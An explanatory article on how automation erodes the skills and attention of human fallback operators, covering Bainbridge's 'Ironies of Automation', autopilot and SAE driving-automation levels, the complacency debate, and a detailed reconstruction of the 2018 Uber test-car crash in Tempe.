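# How automation weakens the human operators meant to back it up

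## What a fallback operator is asked to do

A fallback operator is a person whose job is to step in when an automated system fails or reaches its limits. Airline pilots do this job for most of a flight, because the autopilot does most of the flying. Other examples are the safety driver who sits at the wheel of an automated test car to watch the system and intervene, the radiologist who checks a computer's reading of a scan, and the office worker who must approve each step before an AI system takes it. Because the machine usually works, the person may go for weeks with nothing to correct and then have a few seconds in which the outcome depends on them. Those weeks can weaken the abilities the person will need in those seconds.

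### Noticing and taking over

A fallback operator has two jobs. The first is to notice when the automation is going wrong. *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance to airlines from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes monitoring as comparing where the aircraft is going with where the pilot expects it to go. A pilot who has no expectation cannot make that comparison, however closely they watch the instruments. Many failures also trigger no alarm, because a system working correctly from a wrong number detects no fault. The FAA cites a 2015 sample from the International Air Transport Association, an airline trade body, in which pilots missed 44% of the errors that crews made when entering data into flight computers or using them.

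The other job is the takeover, when a person resumes control. They have to work out what has gone wrong, choose a response and carry it out, sometimes while undoing what the automation had started. People can succeed at one job and fail at the other. An alert driver may see the danger but steer the wrong way, and a skilled pilot can't help if nothing prompts them to act.

Consider a commuter whose car holds its lane and keeps its distance from the car in front. One morning there are roadworks. The crew has painted temporary lines, the old ones still show, and the car follows the old ones towards a barrier. To prevent a crash the driver needs four things:

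- **Attention.** She has to be looking at the road.
- **Knowledge of the system.** If she knows that the car steers by painted lines, two sets of lines will worry her before the car moves at all.
- **Practised skill.** She has to correct the steering firmly without swerving into the next lane.
- **Enough time.** At 100 km/h the car covers about 28 metres every second, so three seconds spent looking up, understanding and gripping the wheel use up more than 80 metres.

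Now suppose she has made this trip for a year without incident. Her attention has drifted to the radio or her phone because watching the road has never made a difference. She has had less practice steering, and she has learned little about how the car finds its lane because the steering felt the same whether the lines were clear or faint. The car also kept steering until its mistake was large, so she had less time to correct it than if she had drifted off course while steering herself.

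Accident investigators and regulators describe the same losses in professionals. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, states in *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* that people are poor monitors of automation. It points to "automation complacency", a disputed term for checking a system too little, typically because it rarely fails. The term covers both deliberate misuse and wandering attention. Employers can make matters worse. The FAA describes an airline that required a passenger announcement whenever the aircraft climbed or descended through 10,000 feet. This distracted one of the pilots from flying just when new altitude instructions and radio frequency changes were likely, and the airline dropped the rule.

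The FAA wants pilots to understand how an automated system works, how to operate and monitor it, and how to respond when it fails or behaves in a way they did not intend. The agency also notes that airline pilots on average fly by hand for only a small part of total flight time, usually during takeoff and landing, and that analyses of accidents and routine flights have identified declining manual skill as a potential weakness. Hand-flying is partly mental work, and in accident and incident reports the FAA finds a pattern of manual-flying errors during abnormal events that come from mistakes in thinking, such as misjudging the situation, rather than from poor physical control.

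The four needs also depend on one another. Pilots need knowledge to direct their attention, because they have to know which instrument matters at a given moment. Time can make up for shortfalls in the other needs. A daydreaming driver who has a minute to respond will probably cope, but even an alert driver may not if there is only half a second.

### What an autopilot does

An autopilot does less of a pilot's job than its name suggests. According to *Automated Flight Control*, an FAA handbook chapter for pilots of small aircraft, it does two things once the pilot has set a target and chosen a mode. It calculates which control movements will reach the target, and it makes them with small motors called servos. If the pilot dials in a heading of 270 degrees, the system reads the current heading and bank angle, works out the direction and size of the turn, picks a suitable bank angle (usually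 30 degrees or less), and moves the controls.

The pilot remains responsible for everything the chosen autopilot mode doesn't control. In heading mode, the autopilot ignores the route in the navigation computer and holds the selected heading until the fuel runs out. The basic navigation mode steers left and right but doesn't control altitude. If the pilot commands a climb steeper than the engines can support, the aircraft "will fly itself into a stall", the condition in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. If the pilot pushes or pulls on the controls while the autopilot is holding an altitude, the autopilot adjusts the aircraft's trim in the opposite direction. The handbook warns that attempts to "help" have led to loss of control and a crash in more than a few cases.

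The pilot must always know which mode the autopilot is in, what that mode does and what would cancel it, and be ready to fly by hand. Airliners have far more elaborate systems and normally two pilots, one flying and the other monitoring. The FAA holds that the flying pilot is always controlling the aircraft, whether the autopilot is on or off. This defines the pilot's duty but leaves open whether someone with their hands in their lap is in control in practice.

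### Levels of driving automation

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, provides the usual vocabulary for automation in cars. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation on any road a typical driver could manage), three of which matter here. The levels describe how the work is divided between person and system, not how good or sophisticated the system is.

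| Level | What the system does | What the person must do | Who responds if the system cannot go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road constantly, correct the system, take over at once when necessary | The driver |
| 3 | Does all the driving, within set conditions | Stay ready to answer a request to take over | The person in the driver's seat, as a rule |
| 4 | Does all the driving, within set conditions | Nothing while the system is on | The system, by bringing the vehicle to a safe state |

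A Level 2 car, like the commuter's above, detects only some hazards, so the driver is always responsible for noticing the rest and for taking over.

At Level 3 the system is responsible for noticing most situations in which the person needs to intervene. The person may look away but must respond when the system issues a request to intervene, and the system must be able to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after that request. SAE International gives no exact figure, but it requires enough time for the person to respond appropriately, which depends on what the person was doing when the request came. The standard also expects a Level 3 user to react to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a broken suspension part, even if no request arrives.

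At Level 4 the vehicle must be able to come to a stable stop without help, which the standard calls reaching a minimal risk condition. It might pull onto the shoulder and switch on its hazard lights. The passenger can be asleep. Some Level 3 cars can also stop themselves in some circumstances, but a Level 4 system must be able to do so whenever the need arises.

These labels describe what the manufacturer intended, so nobody can establish a car's level by testing it. A person also formally keeps their role whatever they are actually doing. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep at the wheel but is still, by definition, the "fallback-ready user". Similarly, a prototype intended for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver has to supervise it constantly. That driver's job is as demanding as a Level 2 driver's, and possibly more so, because the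 system is unfinished.

BMW and Mercedes-Benz have both pulled back from Level 3 automation. BMW's system let drivers turn to other activities at up to 60 km/h on motorways with physically separated lanes, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. BMW dropped it from the 7 Series in 2026, citing limited customer benefit and low demand. Mercedes-Benz shelved its own system, which worked at up to 95 km/h, and now offers a more capable Level 2 system instead, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). Buyers of these cars therefore have to watch the road constantly again, while the automation handles more of the trip than before. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is, however, developing a faster Level 3 system alongside a Level 4 one.

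Regulators are writing rules for the higher levels. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. 蔺 (2026), in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*, reports that a mandatory Chinese national standard, due to take effect in July 2027, will require Level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver is capable of taking over. The SAE definition, by contrast, simply expects the driver to be ready.

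### Why designers add a person, and what independence means

A safeguard is any technical or human layer meant to stop a fault from becoming an accident. Designers have several reasons to make a person one of those layers. The most obvious is that the automation covers only part of the work. The FAA insists that designers automate specific tasks, never "the aircraft" as such, so somebody has to do the rest. Another reason is that nobody can list every failure in advance, and people can improvise in ways that conventional automation mostly cannot. The FAA accepts that airlines cannot train pilots for every possible malfunction, yet it expects crews to recognise and handle failures for which no checklist exists.

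The case for a human backup is even stronger for a prototype, because its makers expect it to fail. The NTSB argues that the danger of those failures depends on the other protections around the system. A human at the controls is an obvious protection to add, and it needs no new engineering.

Fallback operators may also be asked to take responsibility for the outcome, though organisations disagree on whether they should. The FAA tells airlines that pilots remain responsible for the flight path at all times. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving. Making someone responsible for an outcome does not by itself give them the attention or time to change it.

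How much protection a human operator adds depends heavily on how independent the operator is of the automation. Two safeguards are independent if the failure of one does not change the other's chance of failing. Someone who must not oversleep might set two alarm clocks. If both are plugged into the same wall socket, they are not independent, because a power cut stops both. The second clock would still ring if the first one's buzzer broke, but it adds much less safety than a clock with its own battery.

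A single cause can make a human and a machine fail together, like two clocks plugged into the same socket. Low sun can dazzle both a camera and a driver, and a false instrument reading can mislead both an autopilot and a pilot. Unlike the clocks, which don't affect each other, a machine that drives faultlessly for a year changes the person who is supposed to be watching it. The human safeguard may therefore be at its worst when the technical one fails, even though the two share no wire, sensor or line of code.

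### Where the evidence comes from

Much of the public argument about fallback operators stems from a few accidents. In March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking away from the road. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after software called MCAS, responding to false readings from a single sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down as the pilots tried to raise it. In June 2009, the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the airspeed sensors. The crew, suddenly flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft and did not recover.

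Accident reports can reconstruct such events in great detail, often to a fraction of a second, and they show how real people act when their lives are at stake. Investigators can also judge whether a better response would have helped. The NTSB concluded in its report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or soften the impact. A "probable cause" in these reports is meant to help prevent the next accident, and the NTSB does not assign blame or legal liability. The weakness of accident reports as evidence is that investigators mostly see the takeovers that failed, so they cannot work out how often takeovers succeed.

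Experiments are better at isolating causes. A researcher can give one group a reliable system and another an unreliable one, trigger the same failure for both, and measure who notices and how fast. But participants usually know they are in a study, a session may last an hour while a career lasts decades, and failures have to happen far more often than in real life to give researchers enough to measure.

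Operating records cover routine use. Airlines analyse data from ordinary flights and put trained observers in cockpits, and developers of automated cars log when a driver takes over. With enough of these records, researchers can estimate how often something happens in normal use. Comparisons are harder, because the people who choose to use a system, and the roads they use it on, may differ from the rest. Takeover logs may also omit the cases that matter most here, in which a driver should have intervened but didn't notice, and no harm resulted.

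## The theory: why automation leaves people the tasks they do worst

Much of the later work on fallback operators builds on *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It focuses on process plants, where people in a control room keep temperatures, pressures and flows close to their targets. Bainbridge argued that the more advanced a plant's controls become, the more may depend on the operator. She called this an irony because most people would expect the opposite. She took some of her examples from flight decks, and her reasoning applies wherever a person has to take over when a machine fails.

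### Bainbridge's argument

The argument begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and wants to remove them. But designers make mistakes too, and Bainbridge considered their mistakes a major source of operating problems, though she admitted that people who had collected figures were reluctant to publish them. The larger problem is that designers can automate only what they can specify. The operator gets the rest, which may be an odd mix of tasks, none of them chosen because people do them well.

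The tasks left to the operator are mostly watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill. When experienced operators bring a process to a new setting, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to the new level. With a novice, it swings above and below the target. The expert knows by feel how much to adjust and when, but this skill fades without use. An operator who has spent years watching may therefore control the process like a novice after taking over. They adjust, wait to see what happens, and adjust again, unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own last action. Something is probably wrong with the process as well, so the out-of-practice operator needs more skill than usual.

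In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), Barry Strauch matched this description to a cruise ship accident that he had helped the NTSB investigate. The captain and a senior colleague had entered the wrong sea state into the navigation system, raised its steering limit to silence alarms, and handed the watch to the second mate. When the ship began turning more and more sharply, the mate switched to manual steering and made the swings worse. The ship heeled 24 degrees, and 298 people were injured. Bainbridge predicted such swings, but rusty skill may not explain them, because the mate did not know about the settings and so was also trying to correct a problem whose cause he could not see.

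Operators need knowledge to find the cause of a problem, and Bainbridge thought automation erodes that knowledge too. People recall best what they use often. They also come to understand a plant by trying things and seeing what happens, which classroom lessons cannot replace. In 1983, many automated plants still had operators who had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that later generations would never acquire the skills these operators relied on.

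Even an expert has to know what the plant is doing now. An operator in control keeps predictions and plans in mind, such as which tank will fill next and which valve to open before it does. These take time to develop. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over from automation in an emergency has to act before they have had time to understand what the plant is doing.

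Having the operator just watch and call a supervisor if something looks wrong does not solve the problem, because the supervisor's skills will have faded too and watching is itself difficult. Citing Norman Mackworth's experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because a person can copy out a number without taking it in.

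In *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry had been more cautious about vigilance. They pointed out that the research mostly concerned simple perception, such as spotting a light, whereas a pilot's monitoring often involves reasoning. An aircraft that is 100 miles from its destination, flying at 200 miles an hour and burning 100 gallons an hour, needs 50 gallons to get there. If the tanks hold 40, the pilot has a serious problem that no single gauge shows. Wiener and Curry left open whether this kind of monitoring also gets worse with time, so Bainbridge's half hour is better read as a warning than as a fixed limit for every job.

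Finally, Bainbridge argued that even an operator who never got bored could not check each decision as the computer makes it, because the computer can decide faster than a person, weigh more factors and apply more exact criteria. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should decide what is acceptable. Bainbridge called this monitoring job "an impossible task". Her objection is weaker where bad results are obvious, as when a passenger who could never calculate a car's steering can still see that it is heading for a wall.

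Bainbridge also thought the job was miserable because it was boring yet carried great responsibility, and gave operators no chance to gain or keep the abilities that responsibility demands. She knew of one plant where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present.

### How much time the operator has

Whether a person can take over depends on how quickly things go wrong. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting the process down is simple and cheap. An operator can shut it down by hand if there are several minutes to work out what is happening. An aircraft in flight is harder because nobody can shut it down, so a pilot or a machine has to stabilise it.

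Some failures, such as those in a pressurised water nuclear reactor, can develop within a few seconds and without warning. Even an operator who knew the exact state of the plant would be too slow to respond. Bainbridge argued that these processes need a reliable automatic response, however much it costs, and that the plant should not be built if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

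When a failure develops slightly more slowly, operators can sometimes "buy time" with responses they have practised until they no longer have to think. This requires frequent sessions in a realistic simulator and enough understanding of the system to cover every category of failure. If there are still too many actions for the time available, the machine has to perform some of them.

By these standards, the commuter whose car is steering towards a barrier is badly placed to take over. She has only seconds to act, and the car cannot simply switch itself off in moving traffic. A Level 4 vehicle must bring itself to a stable stop, which is much closer to Bainbridge's preferred solution.

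Automation can also use up the time operators have to respond before they know there is a problem. A controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault holds the readings steady, which hides the fault until the controller can't correct any further. Strauch describes a Boeing 747-SP that lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The autopilot steered harder and harder to hold the course, reached its limit and disconnected. The aircraft went into a spiral dive, and the pilots recovered only seconds before it would have hit the sea. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

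Bainbridge's suggestions for keeping operators capable included a short period of hands-on control in every shift. Where that was not possible, they would need simulators. Nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

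Operators get daily practice in a plant with frequent alarms, but almost none in a plant that rarely needs them to step in. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. That investment may reduce the savings on skilled labour that buyers expect from automation.

### Wiener and Curry on the cockpit

Wiener and Curry had reached similar conclusions three years earlier from airline accidents and incidents. They argued that engineers could now automate most cockpit tasks, and that the question was which ones they should automate.

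One of their cases shows how a device meant to prevent an error can cause it. In 1979 a small twin-engined airliner, a Nord 262, took off from Los Angeles with a system that detects a loss of engine power and feathers the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air to cut drag. The system was meant to stop a hurried crew from shutting down the wrong engine. A hose in the sensing mechanism broke, and the system feathered the propeller of a healthy engine. The crew then shut down the other engine, the aircraft came down in the Pacific, and people died.

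Wiener and Curry also distinguished between who controls the aircraft and who monitors, two choices that designers tend to treat as one. People who do both risk fatigue and high workload, while leaving both to machines exposes people to boredom, complacency and fading competence. A pilot can also fly while a machine checks for mistakes, which makes the machine the backup, as with ground-proximity warning systems. After the US Congress required these systems in 1974, collisions with terrain fell sharply, even though pilots complained about false alarms.

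Their evidence on lost skill was thinner. They knew of no accident in which investigators had cited skill loss. They relied on reports from people who trained pilots, including a manager whose airline had doubled part of its training for first officers moving from the highly automated L-1011 to the older Boeing 707. Some of these first officers had spent as little as eight or nine months on the L-1011. Such reports gave researchers a reason to measure skill loss, but researchers could not tell from them how much of it automation had caused.

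### Out of the loop

Researchers now call an operator like Bainbridge's, who lacks a current picture of the plant, "out of the loop". Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied the problem in 1995 by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend decisions. When the program failed, people with a poorer grasp of what was going on (lower "situation awareness") took longer to decide what to do.

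This loss of awareness could have several causes, including poor vigilance, complacency and changes in the feedback a person receives. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause in their experiment was the shift from actively working something out to passively receiving it. NASA teaching slides connect this to the generation effect, in which people remember what they produce themselves better than what they are given. A driver who has navigated across a city can often retrace the route, while a passenger who watched the same streets go by may not be able to.

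If passivity is the cause, telling operators to pay attention will not be enough. Endsley and Kiris found that the loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control the operator kept. Wiener had already argued in the 1980s that pilots should take a more active role in control, with computers supporting their decisions, instead of monitoring automatic devices.

More manual work is not always better, though, because someone too busy steering can also lose track of the situation. Bainbridge cited a study by Arye Ephrath and Laurence Young in which people did better by hand on a single simple task but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another study, pilots reported planning more deeply during aircraft emergencies with the autopilot on, perhaps because it freed them to think.

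### Whether complacency explains anything

In December 1972 the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 approaching Miami became absorbed in a landing-gear light that had failed to come on. They did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged or that the aircraft was slowly descending. An altitude alert sounded, but they did not react to it, and the aircraft crashed into the Everglades. Wiener and Curry classed the accident as a failure to monitor, and many people would call the crew complacent.

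The first problem with the term "complacency" is that its definition varies. According to MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021), the US Aviation Safety Reporting System defines it as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The *Complacency* entry in SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference, defines it in terms of satisfaction with one's own performance, so a pilot could easily be complacent under one definition but not the other.

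Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday explanation that passes for a scientific one. They argued that it replaces one label with another without breaking the idea into things researchers can measure, that no evidence could prove it wrong, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. The reasoning can be circular. In the Everglades crash, for example, we might say the crew missed the descent because they were complacent, when our evidence that they were complacent is that they missed the descent. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to describe what people do and rely less on uncertain inferences about their states of mind.

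Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who wrote in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". To call an operator's assumption unjustified, an investigator needs a standard for how much checking would have been reasonable. If an instrument has been right for ten thousand hours, glancing at it occasionally may be a sensible use of attention, even though the operator could miss a fault that develops between glances.

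Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens answered the wider attack on concepts of this kind by arguing that situation awareness, mental workload and trust are supported by many experiments, can be measured through behaviour, physiology and self-reports, and are distinct from performance. The distinction from performance matters most, because if a researcher can measure what an operator knows before anything fails, poor awareness can predict a slow response instead of being just another name for it. But this argument defends the concept of complacency only indirectly, through its link with trust.

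Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gave a more direct answer in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). After reviewing the experiments, they concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Researchers can test this by removing the competing tasks and seeing whether people get better at checking the automation. The claim also explains complacency more by workload than by character.

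The critics are right that "complacent" explains little when an investigator applies it after an accident, but experiments have shown that people do check automation too little, under conditions that researchers can study. For the Everglades crew, the useful facts are that a faulty light had taken up their attention, that the autopilot stopped holding altitude without their noticing, and that the alert failed to draw them back. Designers and airlines can address each of these, and calling the crew complacent adds nothing else for them to fix.

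### Why the problem has lasted

Strauch found Bainbridge's problems unresolved more than three decades later. He pointed to landings in 1984, 2009 and 2013 in which airliners crashed or ran off the runway after pilots failed to monitor the airspeed, believing the automation was controlling it. In the 2009 accident, near Amsterdam, the crew had selected 144 knots and the speed fell to 107. Airlines usually change their training or procedures after an accident, so crews rarely repeat an error so closely.

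He saw little prospect of a complete solution. Nobody can promise a system free of faults, so regulators and the public will keep demanding human backups, who will keep losing practice. Training could help, but it is an expense that brings in no revenue, so companies have little reason to provide more than regulators require. The airline in the 2013 accident discouraged its pilots from flying by hand, even occasionally. Designers also keep adding functions, and many pilots learn how these work only once they are flying passengers.

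Yet flying became much safer over the same period. Strauch notes that the United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year around 1983, whereas by 2017 its most recent fatal airline jet accident was in 2013. He credits better equipment, procedures, oversight and training, so the decline doesn't show how much automation contributed. It does show that a weaker human backup need not make the whole system more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine fails once in 100 trips and its operator misses one failure in ten, which gives one accident in 1,000 trips. If a better machine fails once in 10,000 trips and its out-of-practice operator misses nine failures in ten, passengers are still safer, with about one accident in 11,000 trips.

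All of this treats the person mainly as a part that may fail. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object that people's variability, which designers try to suppress, also keeps many systems working. Designers plan for work as they imagine it, and operators bridge the gap between that plan and the actual job. In one study they cite, anaesthetic teams had to go through an elaborate setup of a new monitoring system before each heart operation to be able to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The teams came to call the result the "normal" screen, although the designers had not provided such a screen.

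Hollnagel and Dekker also reject the assumption that a machine can replace one part of a person's job and leave the rest unchanged. The assumption holds only if the parts do not affect each other. In Bainbridge's plants they do, because operators learn to rescue the process by running it by hand. Examples of successful improvisation cannot show how often improvising helps, and it can also fail, as it did for the second mate on the cruise ship. But a designer who counts only the errors that automation removes will miss the repairs that people had been making, and may remove those as well.

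## The Uber crash of 2018: a safety driver who stopped watching

Bainbridge argued that people cannot keep watching a machine when they rarely have to intervene. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a camera inside an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, recorded the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, failing to keep watch. She was alone in the car, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop when Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, began pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h), and she died at the scene.

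The NTSB had the car's sensor logs, video of Vasquez at the wheel and records from her phone, so its investigators could work out what she and the car were each doing in the final seconds before the crash.

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
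| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
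| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system detected Herzberg early but never classified her as a pedestrian. It used an object's past positions to help predict its path, but discarded them whenever the object's classification changed. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but after each change the software treated her as a new, stationary object. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane. It also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

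Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than about 0.7 g, or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the system held off braking for one second, a delay called action suppression, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take control. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the operator was the "primary countermeasure" in such situations. But the car gave no signal when the delay began, so Vasquez had to notice the emergency herself.

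When that second was up, braking within the system's limits still could not prevent the collision. Uber had programmed the car to brake hard only if that would avoid a crash, not to make one less severe. Instead, the car sounded an alert a fifth of a second before impact, when Vasquez had already looked up.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to spot Herzberg and start responding. When the radar first detected her, the car was coming out of a curve beneath an overpass. Drivers on a curve tend to watch their own lane, so even a careful driver might have missed her at that point. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the road was straight, Herzberg was entering the lane next to the car's, and the car was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact. A driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. Vasquez looked up about one second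 before impact, too late to stop.

This estimate assumes that Herzberg was easy to see. She appears in the dashcam video only about two seconds before impact, and Tempe's police chief initially said that either a human or a computer would have had difficulty avoiding the collision, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022). But investigators who visited the site at night found it much better lit than the video suggests. Four nights after the crash, a police officer driving the same car at 5 mph and looking for a pedestrian could see a colleague with a bicycle, in dark clothing like Herzberg's, from 637 feet away. The test showed that nothing hid Herzberg from view, but not how soon a driver at 44 mph would have noticed her. In *Death By Uber 4*, a critique of the investigation, Marc Green argues that some normal drivers would have hit her too.

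### The braking system that Uber switched off

The Volvo came from the factory with collision warning and automatic braking. Uber disabled both in autonomous mode because Volvo's radars and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes could receive conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variants of Herzberg's path and walking speed, assuming the driver did not react. In 17 of them, the automatic braking prevented the collision by slowing the car enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph.

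Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the exact count may be unreliable. However, the NTSB also cites a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, that used a dummy pushing a bicycle across the road. A standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Volvo's system would have braked whether or not Vasquez was watching. In the simulation it also sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact, which might have made her look up sooner. Without the system, the car depended most on its operator in sudden emergencies, which leave a person little time to react.

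### Where Vasquez was looking

The car spent 31.5 minutes moving on public roads that night. For nearly 11 of those minutes, or 34%, Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, on the same stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. The five-second glance before the crash was therefore not unusual for her that evening.

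Records from a streaming service show that Vasquez's account was playing a television show from 9:16 pm to 9:59 pm, which covers the whole trip. The crash happened at 9:58. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, where operators logged events, but the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said she had been reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her right knee, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat.

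The camera recorded the direction of her gaze but not what she was looking at, so the video alone cannot settle this dispute. The answer affects how harshly to judge her, but it matters less for understanding how the safeguard failed, since her eyes were off the road either way.

The car had alerted Vasquez to take over once during the trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, because the automation was disengaging. She took control three seconds later, so she could evidently respond when prompted. A response that quick might just have been enough if the car had alerted her when it first detected Herzberg, because the NTSB calculated that full braking within 3.5 seconds of that moment would have stopped the car in time. But at that point the software classified Herzberg as a vehicle outside the car's path. A car that sounded an alert for every such object would do so constantly, and operators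 would soon learn to ignore it.

### How the job had changed

When Vasquez started training in the summer of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. The one in the driver's seat watched the road, ready to take over, while the other used a laptop to note anything unusual. According to Wired, the first would ideally call out cyclists, pedestrians and stop signs, and the second would check that the system had detected each one. Having to call things out made the first operator look for them, which made the job more active, as Endsley and Kiris's findings suggest it should be. The second operator could also notice if the first went quiet.

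Uber combined the two jobs in September and October 2017, about five months before the crash. It had installed a tablet that made logging simpler, and it told the NTSB that using one operator per car let it run more cars. The remaining operator now had to watch the road, keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and log events on a screen, which required looking away from the road. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, told Wired that companies would typically use a solo driver only with more mature software, and that his colleagues in training were "very uneasy" about the change.

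Several operators told Wired that they found it harder to concentrate as the cars improved and they no longer had a colleague to talk to. It had been easier when the cars made frequent and dramatic mistakes. On his first day alone in a car in Pittsburgh, Adam Caplinger took a photograph at a red light and reported himself. Managers showed him video of himself still typing on his phone after the car had moved off, which he did not remember doing, and fired him. They also fired Flavio Beltran, who had designed the office poster warning operators not to use their phones, after he photographed an aircraft's vapour trail. Both men said they would not have taken the pictures with a second person in the car.

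Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. It fired nine and retrained the rest. The true number was probably higher, because supervisors rarely reviewed video from the cameras pointed at operators, usually only after someone had reported a possible offence. Operators worked in pairs for some of those months, so the total cannot show how much working alone added to the problem.

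The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record, and in late 2017 Uber rewarded her performance based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measured whether she watched the road.

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck operation, emailed executives and urged them to put a second operator back in each car. Miller wrote that in February a car had been "damaged nearly every other day", according to Fortune (2018), and blamed poor behaviour by operators or the technology. The NTSB reported a lower rate, with 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months, most of them caused by other vehicles hitting Uber's. Miller may have included damage that happened while people were driving the cars.

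### Complacency or a deliberate breach

The NTSB concluded that Vasquez's prolonged distraction was "a typical effect of automation complacency". It also called her 26.5-second look down a clear example of deliberate engagement in distraction. Both can be true. A person can choose to put on a television show, and can feel safe choosing it because months of uneventful laps have taught her that nothing will happen. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, took this view in a separate statement. He wrote that Vasquez knew the rule against phones, and he explained her behaviour by the 73 times she had made the same trip successfully. (The NTSB counts 73 completed runs in autonomous mode. Wired counts the two laps on the night of the crash as the 72nd and 73rd, which would make 71 before that evening.)

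The show started streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road. A vigilance decrement, in which people detect less the longer they watch, cannot explain a distraction that began before there was any traffic to watch. Complacency built up over earlier shifts could explain it. So could ordinary disregard for a rule, which requires no automation, since people also use their phones in cars they are steering themselves.

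Other operators' lapses make it harder to blame the crash entirely on Vasquez's character. Google saw similar lapses in 2013, according to Wired, when it let employees commute in prototype cars on condition that they watched the road. Some typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes or slept, and Google ended the experiment within weeks. But many of Vasquez's colleagues took pride in preventing crashes and blamed her. Even Beltran thought watching a show was far worse than his own offence.

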